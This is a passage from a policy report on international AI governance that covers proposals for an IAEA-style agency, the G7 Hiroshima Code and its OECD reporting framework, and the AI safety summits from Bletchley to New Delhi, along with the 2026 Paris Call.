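For each model they described the precedents that writers usually cite, some neglected ones, the proposals for AI and the criticisms. They counted 47 proposals in the first version, published in 2023, and 49 in the current one, which also includes 35 commonly cited precedents and 24 neglected ones. Proposals for enforcement were especially numerous, and the IAEA was their most prominent precedent.

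Maas and Villalobos looked only for proposals to create new institutions, so their counts do not show how many experts wanted them. They left aside three other approaches: relying on national laws with effects abroad, applying existing international law to AI, and adapting existing organisations. They warned that governments had come to prefer extending existing rules and organisations, and that the United States in particular was moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements. They also found most of the proposals vague about how the new institution would work.

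### Objections and replies

An IAEA inspector counts nuclear material, but it was much less clear what an AI inspector would look for. In 2023 experts disagreed about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, and no one could reliably predict what a new system would be able to do. Kaushik and Korda, quoted by Maas and Villalobos, compared regulating AI indiscriminately to regulating "the concept of nuclear fission itself". OpenAI's threshold partly addresses this objection, since an agency would examine only the largest projects, but it does not define which results inspectors should treat as dangerous. Macon-Cooney and colleagues accepted that nobody knew yet, so they wanted one institution to do both research and regulation.

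Another critic, Stewart, thought people had chosen the wrong part of the IAEA to copy. Since inspectors could not track AI as they do nuclear material, he recommended copying the Agency's advisory missions, in which outside specialists assess how prepared a country is to regulate a nuclear programme. Such a mission needs no agreed measure of dangerous AI, but it gives much less warning than inspections do if a government intends to cheat.

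Guterres himself raised two further difficulties at the Security Council: powerful models were already available to the public, and people could move AI tools around the world "leaving very little trace". Ho and colleagues replied that training the most advanced systems still took large amounts of computing power, which inspectors could look for in data centres. A few countries also dominated cloud computing and the supply of advanced chips, so their governments could control much of what developers needed.

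This is a good answer for systems that developers have yet to train, but it does little about a finished model that someone steals or publishes. It also weakens with time. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a system that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later, and a threshold set to catch the first developer would miss later ones. Ho and colleagues recognised the problem and suggested that governments might eventually need to control the inputs to AI or the forms in which people could use it.

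Guterres's remaining concern was that private companies led the field, whereas the IAEA had developed by working with governments. ICAO offers a solution, because it reviews national regulators and leaves them to supervise the airlines. Ho's co-author Robert Trager and others applied the same idea to AI. Their international organisation would certify countries whose regulators met common standards, and members would restrict trade with uncertified countries. National regulators would handle most of the companies' secrets, which should make the scheme easier for the companies to accept. But it would depend on the few governments with leading AI companies being willing to regulate them strictly.

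Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objected to central control of any kind. He argued that if governments restricted access to the most advanced AI, the companies that already had it and anyone willing to steal it would gain power over everyone else. A licensing threshold written by OpenAI gave some support to his concern about companies, even though OpenAI wanted to exempt smaller developers.

Perhaps the hardest problem was how long such institutions take to develop. The IAEA adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, four years after it opened, and didn't have the Additional Protocol until 1997. Roberts pointed out that the IPCC, often treated as quick and easy to copy, had followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments. Drexel and Depp also doubted that governments would ever agree to inspections as intrusive as the IAEA's, even if the technical problems could be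 solved.

The usual reply was to start small. OpenAI suggested voluntary steps by companies, Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted Britain to start without waiting for its allies, and Ho and colleagues thought that a group of leading AI states could deal with urgent risks first. A small group can act sooner, but Ho and colleagues admitted that countries left out at the start may be harder to recruit later, which would be a serious weakness if one of them were China.

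### The first official responses

By September, seven large technology companies in the United States had agreed to rules on safety, security and trust, as von der Leyen told the Parliament. She wanted European companies to commit to the principles of the EU's AI Act before it took effect. Both steps fit the first, voluntary stage of OpenAI's plan, though neither involved an international inspector.

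In an October speech, Sunak went on to propose an expert panel inspired by the IPCC. Guterres had already said in June that he would not set up a competing summit and would support the British one, provided serious work came first. Only governments could found a new agency, so Guterres appointed advisers who could recommend one. In October, he presented this High-Level Advisory Body on AI as "the starting point" in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*.

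## The G7 Hiroshima Process, 2023 to 2026

At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders launched talks on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The summit ended on 21 May, the day before OpenAI's leaders published their proposal for an international authority. Japan held the chair, as it had at Takamatsu in 2016, and the talks again led to voluntary principles for developers. This time the G7 added a detailed code and, later, a way for companies to report how they follow it.

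### From the summit to the Code

On 31 May, Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, announced that the EU and the United States would draft a voluntary code for AI companies to use until formal regulation took effect. They planned to present it to G7 leaders as a joint proposal and encourage companies to sign up, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023).

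In July the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The commitments included testing new models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) from theft, and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which sets out the commitments, also said the administration would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

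The G7 published 11 guiding principles and the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023. According to the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*, the governments used a stakeholder survey to write the principles, then based the Code on them. On 1 December, digital ministers endorsed a package containing both. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe the package as the first on AI policy that the G7 leaders had agreed.

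Under the Code, developers should test systems for risks before and after release, look for misuse, and publish reports on what the systems can do and where they fail. They should share information about incidents, adopt risk-management policies, protect their models from theft and, where technically possible, mark AI-generated content. The remaining actions concern safety research, the use of AI on problems such as climate change and disease, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

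All of this is voluntary guidance, meant to serve until governments write more lasting rules. Organisations "may endorse" the Code, but the text has no procedure for signing it. In early 2024, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) observed that companies had formally accepted their national commitments but not the Code. The paper counted 12 transparency provisions in the Code, with seven about the model, five about what happens after release, and none about the resources used to build it.

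### Where the wording came from

The drafters named one text that the Code builds on, the OECD AI Principles of 2019. The Code's passage on traceability "in relation to datasets, processes, and decisions" follows the OECD text closely, and its call for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy" AI repeats the title that the OECD gave its principles. But the OECD text is short and general, and most of the Code's operational detail comes from a different source.

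| Subject | White House commitments, July 2023 | G7 Code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | AI may "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" | Nearly the same clause, with nuclear weapons and non-state actors added |
| Hacking | Testers should attend to it, "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications" | The same clause, with "aid" changed to "enable" earlier in the sentence |
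| Self-replication | Models may "make copies of themselves" | The same risk, with models that train other models added |
| Flaws found by outsiders | "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" | The same three incentives in the same order |
| Insider threats | Detection "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets" | Identical wording |
| Marking of AI content | Data should include "an identifier of the service or model that created the content" | Identical wording, also with an exemption for user information |
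| Public reports | "significant limitations in performance that have implications for the domains of appropriate use" | Identical wording |

The drafters copied these rules from the American text. The wording is distinctive, the American text is three months older, and its sponsors had announced that they wanted an international code. The drafters also kept some of the language of a pledge. The Code is guidance for organisations that had not necessarily promised anything, yet one passage refers to "Organizations making these commitments", much as the White House text refers to companies "making this commitment". Inflection, one of the seven companies, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the Code built on commitments "like those made at the White House in July".

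The G7 softened some of what it copied. In July the companies had committed to set up bounties or similar rewards for people who report flaws, or to include AI in their existing schemes. Under the Code, organisations "are encouraged to consider" ways for outsiders to report flaws, such as bounties. The Code's scope is also vaguer. The American commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than any yet released, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 named as reference points. The Code covers "the most advanced AI systems" and names no reference models.

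The governments also included separate actions in the Code on risk-management policies, technical standards and data protection, which the White House text mentions at most in passing. The Code calls on developers to respect human rights and democratic values, and describes systems that undermine those values or pose substantial risks to safety as "not acceptable". These additions are closer to the OECD Principles than to the White House text.

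Borrowing from the White House gave the other G7 governments a text that the largest American developers had already largely accepted, and left those companies with less to change. Some of the promises were very broad. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored companies on their public conduct, assessed the general commitment to "advancing AI safety research" by checking whether a company produces safety research or research tools. Any large developer could probably meet that standard, and the Code's action on research is no more demanding.

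### The guidelines for multinational companies

The Code also mentions two older standards for business, the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Governments first adopted the OECD Guidelines in 1976 as recommendations to companies on matters such as employment and competition, and later added human rights and the environment. Since 2011 they have included a general duty of due diligence, which means a company should look for harm its business may cause, prevent or reduce it, and account publicly for what it has done.

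The Code's first action, to "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks", follows much the same sequence. Risk managers in many fields work this way, however, so the similarity does not show that the drafters borrowed the sequence. They cited the Guidelines as a standard companies should already be following, not as a model for the Code.

The Hiroshima Code omits the Guidelines' complaints system. Every government that adheres to the Guidelines must maintain a National Contact Point, an office where a trade union, campaign group or individual can complain about a company. The office can't fine anyone, but it can offer mediation and publish a statement about the case. Someone who believes a developer has ignored the Hiroshima Code has no equivalent office, although they may be able to complain under the Guidelines themselves.

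The OECD (2026) published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* more than two years after the Code, so the guidance cannot be a source for the Code. However, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the current reporting scheme as aligned with the guidance.

### The OECD takes on the monitoring

The G7 governments had promised in the Code to propose monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. On 15 March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the digital ministers committed at Trento to monitoring how organisations applied the Code. Their working group then asked the OECD to find a method, and the leaders confirmed the plan at their summit in Apulia.

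The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) describes how the OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from companies, academics and civil society groups. The OECD tested it between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries, including Israel, Spain and Switzerland, and presented the results to the G7 on 18 September. Companies already had other voluntary texts to follow, including commitments several had made at the Seoul summit in May, so the OECD promised to compare existing AI reporting schemes and cut duplication. It also planned an online form and a brand that participants could use.

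The G7 used an existing body, the OECD, which applied its usual method. Companies would describe their own practices for publication, as governments already did under the OECD's AI Recommendation.

An even closer parallel dates from 2022, when the OECD launched a voluntary framework for online platforms to report on how they handle terrorist and violent extremist content. Platforms complete a standard questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers. The organisation, the method and the reliance on goodwill are the same, and OECD officials almost certainly knew about the earlier scheme. But the G7 doesn't mention it in its account of the pilot, so this report counts it as a resemblance.

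### How an organisation reports

The OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describe the first questionnaire, and the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the rules for handling reports. The process has five steps:

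1. The organisation checks that it is eligible. It must develop or deploy advanced AI and be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation.
2. It answers every question. The first version had 39, in seven sections: identifying risks, managing them and keeping information secure, public reporting on AI systems, internal governance and incidents, marking AI content, safety research, and benefits to society.
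3. It attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
4. The OECD's staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work. They may ask for supporting information that stays private, but they do not assess whether the answers are true or the practices any good.
5. The OECD publishes the whole report online and lists the organisation, with its logo, under the Hiroshima process brand. The organisation must report again within 12 months to stay on the list.

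The OECD warns that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code. It may remove an organisation that misses a deadline, gives inaccurate information or acts in a way that contradicts its report. But the OECD does not check the substance of reports, so a false one would probably be discovered only if a journalist, regulator, employee or rival exposed it.

Japan and its partners have built a "Friends Group" of 57 countries and one region that back the Hiroshima principles. Bogen and colleagues found that, under the eligibility rule, organisations from 13 of those countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, cannot report.

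### The reports of 2025

Thirteen companies had promised at the launch to complete the questionnaire, according to *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all 13 completed it. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, dates the publication of the first 19 reports to April 2025, while Bogen and colleagues date it to the beginning of May. Five more organisations had reported by late November, and the OECD's final count for the year was 25.

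Bogen and colleagues studied 24 organisations. Nine were Japanese, seven were American, Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. Eighteen had at least 250 employees. The rest were much smaller and included a Korean preparatory school. Microsoft's report was the longest at 60 pages, while the school's ran to 14 and Anthropic's to ten. Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral are not on the list. No Chinese developers are on it either, because China belongs to none of the eligible groups.

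*How are AI developers managing risks?*, a study for the OECD by Perset and Fialho Esposito, concentrates on the practices that organisations described in the first 20 reports. According to *G7 AI transparency reporting*, an OECD summary of the findings, many organisations used red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had gone beyond trials of technical marks such as watermarks. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while suppliers to other businesses gave information mainly through contracts.

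Bogen and colleagues were less encouraging about how useful the reports were to outside readers. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policy, ten mixed this with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about models. Eight wrote as developers, six wrote as deployers, and the rest took other approaches. A customer comparing two suppliers could easily find that their reports covered different things. A third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other pages, which companies can later change or delete.

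The answers were mostly general and hard to verify, partly because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" Organisations described their tests but seldom gave error rates or scores, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny had the staff to say more, but gave less detail than others and pointed readers to documents they had already published.

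Bogen and colleagues also surveyed 110 people recruited through professional networks and mailing lists, a method that probably overstates how well known the framework is. About half had heard of it but didn't know it in detail. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that had advised on the questionnaire submitted a report. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, are donors to Brookings, and one of the researchers moved to Amazon's cloud business before publication. If those ties had any effect, they presumably softened the criticism.

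### Version 2.0 and the absentees

The OECD tested a revised questionnaire in early 2026 with organisations from seven countries and launched it in Paris on 28 May, during France's G7 presidency. Version 2.0 separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to them (OECD, 2026). It is simpler for small firms and includes questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, which partly addresses the complaint about comparability.

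More than 50 organisations promised to use the new version. They included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, the Canadian developer Cohere and many small French companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the list, although Google and Anthropic had both reported in 2025. An organisation can report without first making a pledge, so absence from the list doesn't prove that any of the four did not report.

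Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026), in *Inside AI risk management*, counted 31 reports between June and September. At least 20 or so of the organisations that had made the pledge therefore hadn't reported by then. The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but will now consider those that arrive by 15 January 2027.

The new questions on agents have produced some figures that the first version could not. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) finds that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, and that 20 of those reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the model and the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach. This matters because the harm an agent can do depends heavily on what it has access to. The figures are still based on the organisations' own reports.

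### Whether reporting changes practice

Supporters of the framework argue first that preparing a report helps the company itself. Researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations for *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*. Many of the organisations said that coordinating departments, agreeing on terms and clarifying who was responsible for what had been as valuable as the finished report. Bogen and colleagues likewise thought the exercise could help a company with less developed procedures find gaps.

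Publishing the reports may put some outside pressure on companies. Business customers can ask about a practice described in a report, and a company that makes a false public statement takes a legal risk it would avoid by staying silent. Bogen and colleagues suggested that governments and large buyers could favour companies with good reports when awarding contracts, which would give other companies a reason to take part.

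*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes a longer-term argument based on the history of climate reporting. Companies first reported emissions in inconsistent ways, until a task force issued common recommendations in 2017. Researchers could then compare companies, and regulators could turn the recommendations into compulsory standards. According to the paper, AI reporting is at the start of the same process, and the Hiroshima framework is an early attempt at a common format.

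The strongest figure in that history, however, comes from compulsory reporting. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their emissions in annual reports, the companies cut them by about 8 per cent relative to European competitors. There is also no agreed unit for the quality of a company's safety testing, as there is for emissions. The British result therefore gives some reason to expect results from a legal duty to report measurable facts, but much less reason to expect them from a voluntary questionnaire.

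Companies that choose to report are also likely to be those that have good practices to describe. The interviews show that companies valued reporting, but not that it led them to build safer systems. To show that, a study would have to compare companies' conduct before and after reporting, or compare them with similar companies that did not report, and none of the studies of the Hiroshima reports did either.

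Ranking the reports would put more pressure on weak performers. But when researchers presented a draft scoring system in Tokyo in June 2025, several people at the meeting objected strongly that scores would discourage participation and reward companies for looking good. They may be right, since companies can leave the scheme at any time. Without some form of comparison, however, the framework loses the peer pressure that the OECD relies on when it monitors governments.

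Companies are selective about the risks they mention when disclosure is voluntary. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that 32 per cent of the top 100 acknowledged no AI risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 per cent misalignment, the risk that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire does not require a company to name the risks it faces. Saeri and colleagues want reporting frameworks to include questions about those risks and the measures that address each one. Bogen and colleagues say companies should also state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was and what they found.

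European law may make some of the reports more reliable without any change to the framework. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) describes a comparison by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, which found that 80 per cent of the questions in version 2.0 concern matters covered by the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Of those, 58 per cent, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire, align strongly or partly with the European requirements. A company can answer these questions with evidence it has prepared for European regulators, and it has good reason not to tell the public something different.

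## Bletchley and the summits that followed, 2023 to 2026

While the G7 was drafting the Hiroshima Code, the British government was preparing the summit that Rishi Sunak had announced in June 2023. Press reports that June said the plan also included a watchdog similar to the IAEA and a research laboratory inspired by CERN. By late October Sunak was offering a national testing institute and an expert report instead.

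### How the British plan changed

Sunak presented the new plan at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, six days before the summit opened. Companies should not be "marking their own homework", he said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), so Britain would create an AI Safety Institute to test new models for risks ranging from social harms to a loss of human control. He wanted the summit to agree the first international statement on those risks. He would also propose that participants choose experts for an international panel to report on the state of AI science. The IPCC was the only older institution he cited as an example. In *Rishi Sunak seeks 'peace of mind' about AI dangers*, Stickings reported in The National that the summit would be asked to approve an AI equivalent of the IPCC.

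Sunak did not mention the watchdog or the laboratory in the speech, but he did say that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. That is a reason to delay a watchdog, but a weak reason to drop a shared laboratory, which could have improved understanding.

He also said that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, which may explain more. A government that believes this will want to test models itself and decide afterwards what to share. Britain also had "privileged access" to some companies' models, which an international body would have had to negotiate for itself. These are inferences from a speech about other things, and the June plan may never have been firm.

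The institute took on some of the testing meant for Sentinel, the laboratory that Tony Blair and William Hague had proposed in June. They had proposed turning Sentinel into an international regulator, whereas Sunak promised only to make the institute's work available to the world.

### Bletchley, November 2023

Britain convened the summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Frontier AI meant the most capable general-purpose models. A week before the summit, few senior leaders had confirmed they would attend, and it was unclear whether China would accept its invitation. Both China and the United States attended.

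The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, and New Zealand joined a year later. The governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models, whether through deliberate misuse or through systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend. They agreed to identify shared risks, gather evidence on them and develop their own national policies. They also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

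The Bletchley Declaration did not create an agency or oblige anyone to report. The phrase "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" appears in it four times, each time as a channel for future cooperation. The wording was chosen to avoid committing governments to a new organisation. Governments also only "encourage" companies to be open, in whatever way suits the context, about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

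A more practical agreement covered fewer countries. In his closing speech on 2 November, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced that "like-minded governments" and AI companies would work together on testing models before release. China was not among those governments. He said the agreement built on the G7's Hiroshima process and the Global Partnership on AI, and that the new British and American institutes made it possible. The summit series therefore began with both a general statement that rivals could sign and a working arrangement among allies.

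Sunak again said the IPCC had inspired the expert panel, which Yoshua Bengio would lead. He named no precedent for the summit itself in either speech.

The Declaration gave nobody the job of checking what governments did next, but some of the promises are easy to check. Bengio's group published an interim report in May 2024 and a full one in January 2025. South Korea and France both hosted summits, as Sunak had said they would, though France's slipped from 2024 to 2025.

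### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea held the second summit, with Britain as co-host, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its main result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed to by sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, explaining at what level it would consider a severe risk intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

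This was a firmer promise than anything in the Bletchley Declaration or the Hiroshima Code, because it had a deadline and outsiders could see whether a company had met it. But each company chose its own limit, and the signatories did not appoint anyone to judge whether a company's framework was good or whether the company was following it.

Governments signed separate texts. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect their safety institutes and similar bodies. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

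The deadline seems to have had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when the summit opened, so the promise changed little for them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit, though they might have published them anyway.

### Paris, February 2025

Macron called the third meeting the AI Action Summit, and India helped organise it. Much of the attention went to investment. Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion fund for Europe.

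*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence and security institute RUSI, says that in Paris "discussions of risk were not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations hired hotel rooms around the city to present on security threats and the companies' safety frameworks, and Bengio's newly published report was discussed in a back room. If that account is right, the summit that was meant to be the deadline for the Seoul frameworks had no proper place in its programme to examine them.

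The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that fifty-eight countries, including China, France and India, signed a declaration in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The European Union and the African Union Commission also signed, but the United States and Britain refused.

Their reasons were nearly opposite. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back.

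The declaration's text supports the British complaint. In the slides *Paris AI Summit summary*, Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, found nothing concrete in the declaration about risk or safety, and no mention of the expert report that the Bletchley summit had commissioned. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said it ignored the consensus reached at Bletchley. Because the declaration contained no safety promise, no one could later check whether its signatories had kept one.

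### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South. Governments began the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) with the principle that AI's promise is best realised when "its benefits are shared by humanity". They then addressed wider access, health care, education, transparency and ethical safeguards.

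The New Delhi Declaration was released a day later than expected, with the support of both the United States and China, according to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Fortune, 2026). The number of supporters later grew. *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91 countries and organisations. None of them took on a concrete obligation, and the declaration highlighted voluntary projects, including one to pool research capabilities across borders.

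Despite its support, the United States still opposed international oversight. Michael Kratsios rejected such oversight in an address in which he also urged countries to build their own AI capability on American technology.

Companies made two voluntary promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They would publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, so that researchers could study the effects on jobs and productivity. They would also test their systems better in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, according to the consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). The second promise is somewhat relevant to safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in a language its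 developer hardly tested. Both promises are much weaker than the Seoul promise to stop work on a model whose risks a company cannot control.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, told Nolan he was pleased to see any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

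### The Paris Call and the road to Geneva

Macron returned to the subject of AI safety nine months later, outside the summit series. On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the annual Paris Peace Forum, he brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The list of signatories changed within hours. On the day itself, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and noted that others could still join. The next morning's list, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft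 and Mistral appear on both lists. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the meeting, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Britain's signature fits the reason it gave for refusing in February 2025. The new text deals directly with cyberattacks, with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and with loss of control. The signatories agreed to

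- build a common framework for testing advanced models and managing their risks, and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format;
- follow safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, with independent evaluation;
- share warnings of serious incidents, and consider whether they need a new mechanism for doing so;
- give whistleblowers a safe way to report serious risks, which is a task for governments.

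Developers also promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. This promise goes further than the Hiroshima Code and covers unreleased models.

Other promises are looser. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could read as permission to carry on as before. The signatories set no shared limit on risk. CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, told Stanciuc that the Call lacked teeth. The word "verification" appears among the urgent priorities in the Dutch text and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but not in the Canadian version. No version describes an international verification procedure.

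The signatories said they were building on the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting at Evian, a UN Security Council meeting in September and an earlier appeal for control of frontier models. They also gave the network of safety institutes a role in making test results comparable. Of the four summits in the series, they named only Seoul, the one where companies had made a specific safety promise.

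They left out a likely precedent, the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace. Macron launched it in November 2018, in the same week as that year's Paris Peace Forum and on the same day as the UNESCO speech in which he promised an IPCC for AI. It too was a voluntary text that governments, companies and civil groups could sign, then or later, and Microsoft was a prominent supporter. The host, the name and the method are the same. Macron's staff can hardly have overlooked the earlier Call, but without a statement from them, the resemblance doesn't show that they used it as a model.

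The next full summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Its motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government's priorities are AI as a source of innovation and social progress, and the conditions for developing it responsibly. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost at nearly six million francs and reports that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, will direct the preparations. She brings experience of CERN to the summit, but her task is to organise a conference rather than design a laboratory. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

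### Two older kinds of summit

The AI summits have something in common with the Nuclear Security Summits and the climate conferences. President Barack Obama began the nuclear summits in 2010 to keep plutonium and highly enriched uranium away from terrorists. Leaders met four times, in Washington, Seoul, The Hague and Washington again. Governments have held the climate conferences almost every year since 1995 under a treaty they agreed in 1992.

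| | Nuclear Security Summits | Climate conferences | AI summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None | The 1992 climate treaty and later agreements | None |
| Participants | About 50 invited countries | Nearly every country | From 28 countries at Bletchley to more than 80 at New Delhi |
| Main promises | Voluntary pledges by individual countries or small groups | Treaty duties and national targets | General declarations by governments, voluntary commitments by companies |
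| Follow-up | Countries described their progress at the next summit | Regular national reports, which experts review | No common procedure |
| Permanent staff | None | A secretariat in Bonn | None |
| End | The fourth summit, in 2016 | None planned | None planned |

The nuclear summits worked largely because leaders would have been embarrassed to stand beside fifty others with nothing to announce. The summits also gave officials at home a deadline. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium, and the last of it left the country in March 2012, shortly before the second summit. The safety frameworks that companies published just before the Paris summit seem to reflect the same pressure. But whether uranium has left a country is a clear-cut fact, while a company can publish a framework on time and still set its limits too high. The nuclear pledges also came from governments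 that owned or regulated the material, whereas the most specific pledges at the AI summits have come from companies.

Obama's nuclear security summits had a planned ending. At the last one, leaders gave the remaining work to five existing bodies, including the IAEA and Interpol. The AI summits have no such plan and no assurance of continuing. Each one depends on a government volunteering to host, and Knott noted that the Paris declaration did not really secure a successor. The host also chooses the theme, which is how the focus could shift from catastrophic risk to investment in little more than a year.

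Climate conferences also change host and president each year, but their agenda comes from a treaty, and a secretariat in Bonn keeps the records and prepares the next meeting. A government that dislikes one year's outcome must still submit the reports the treaty requires unless it formally leaves. At an AI summit, a government that dislikes the text can decline to sign it, as Britain and the United States did in Paris, and has no obligations afterwards. The climate system is slow, however, because nearly 200 parties decide by consensus.

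Sunak's two speeches, the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris Call don't name either series as a model. Sunak did praise the IPCC, but only in connection with the expert report, and the IPCC is separate from the climate conferences, though it assesses science for their negotiators. On this evidence, the AI summits only resemble the two series, and they resemble the nuclear one more closely.

### Safety against breadth

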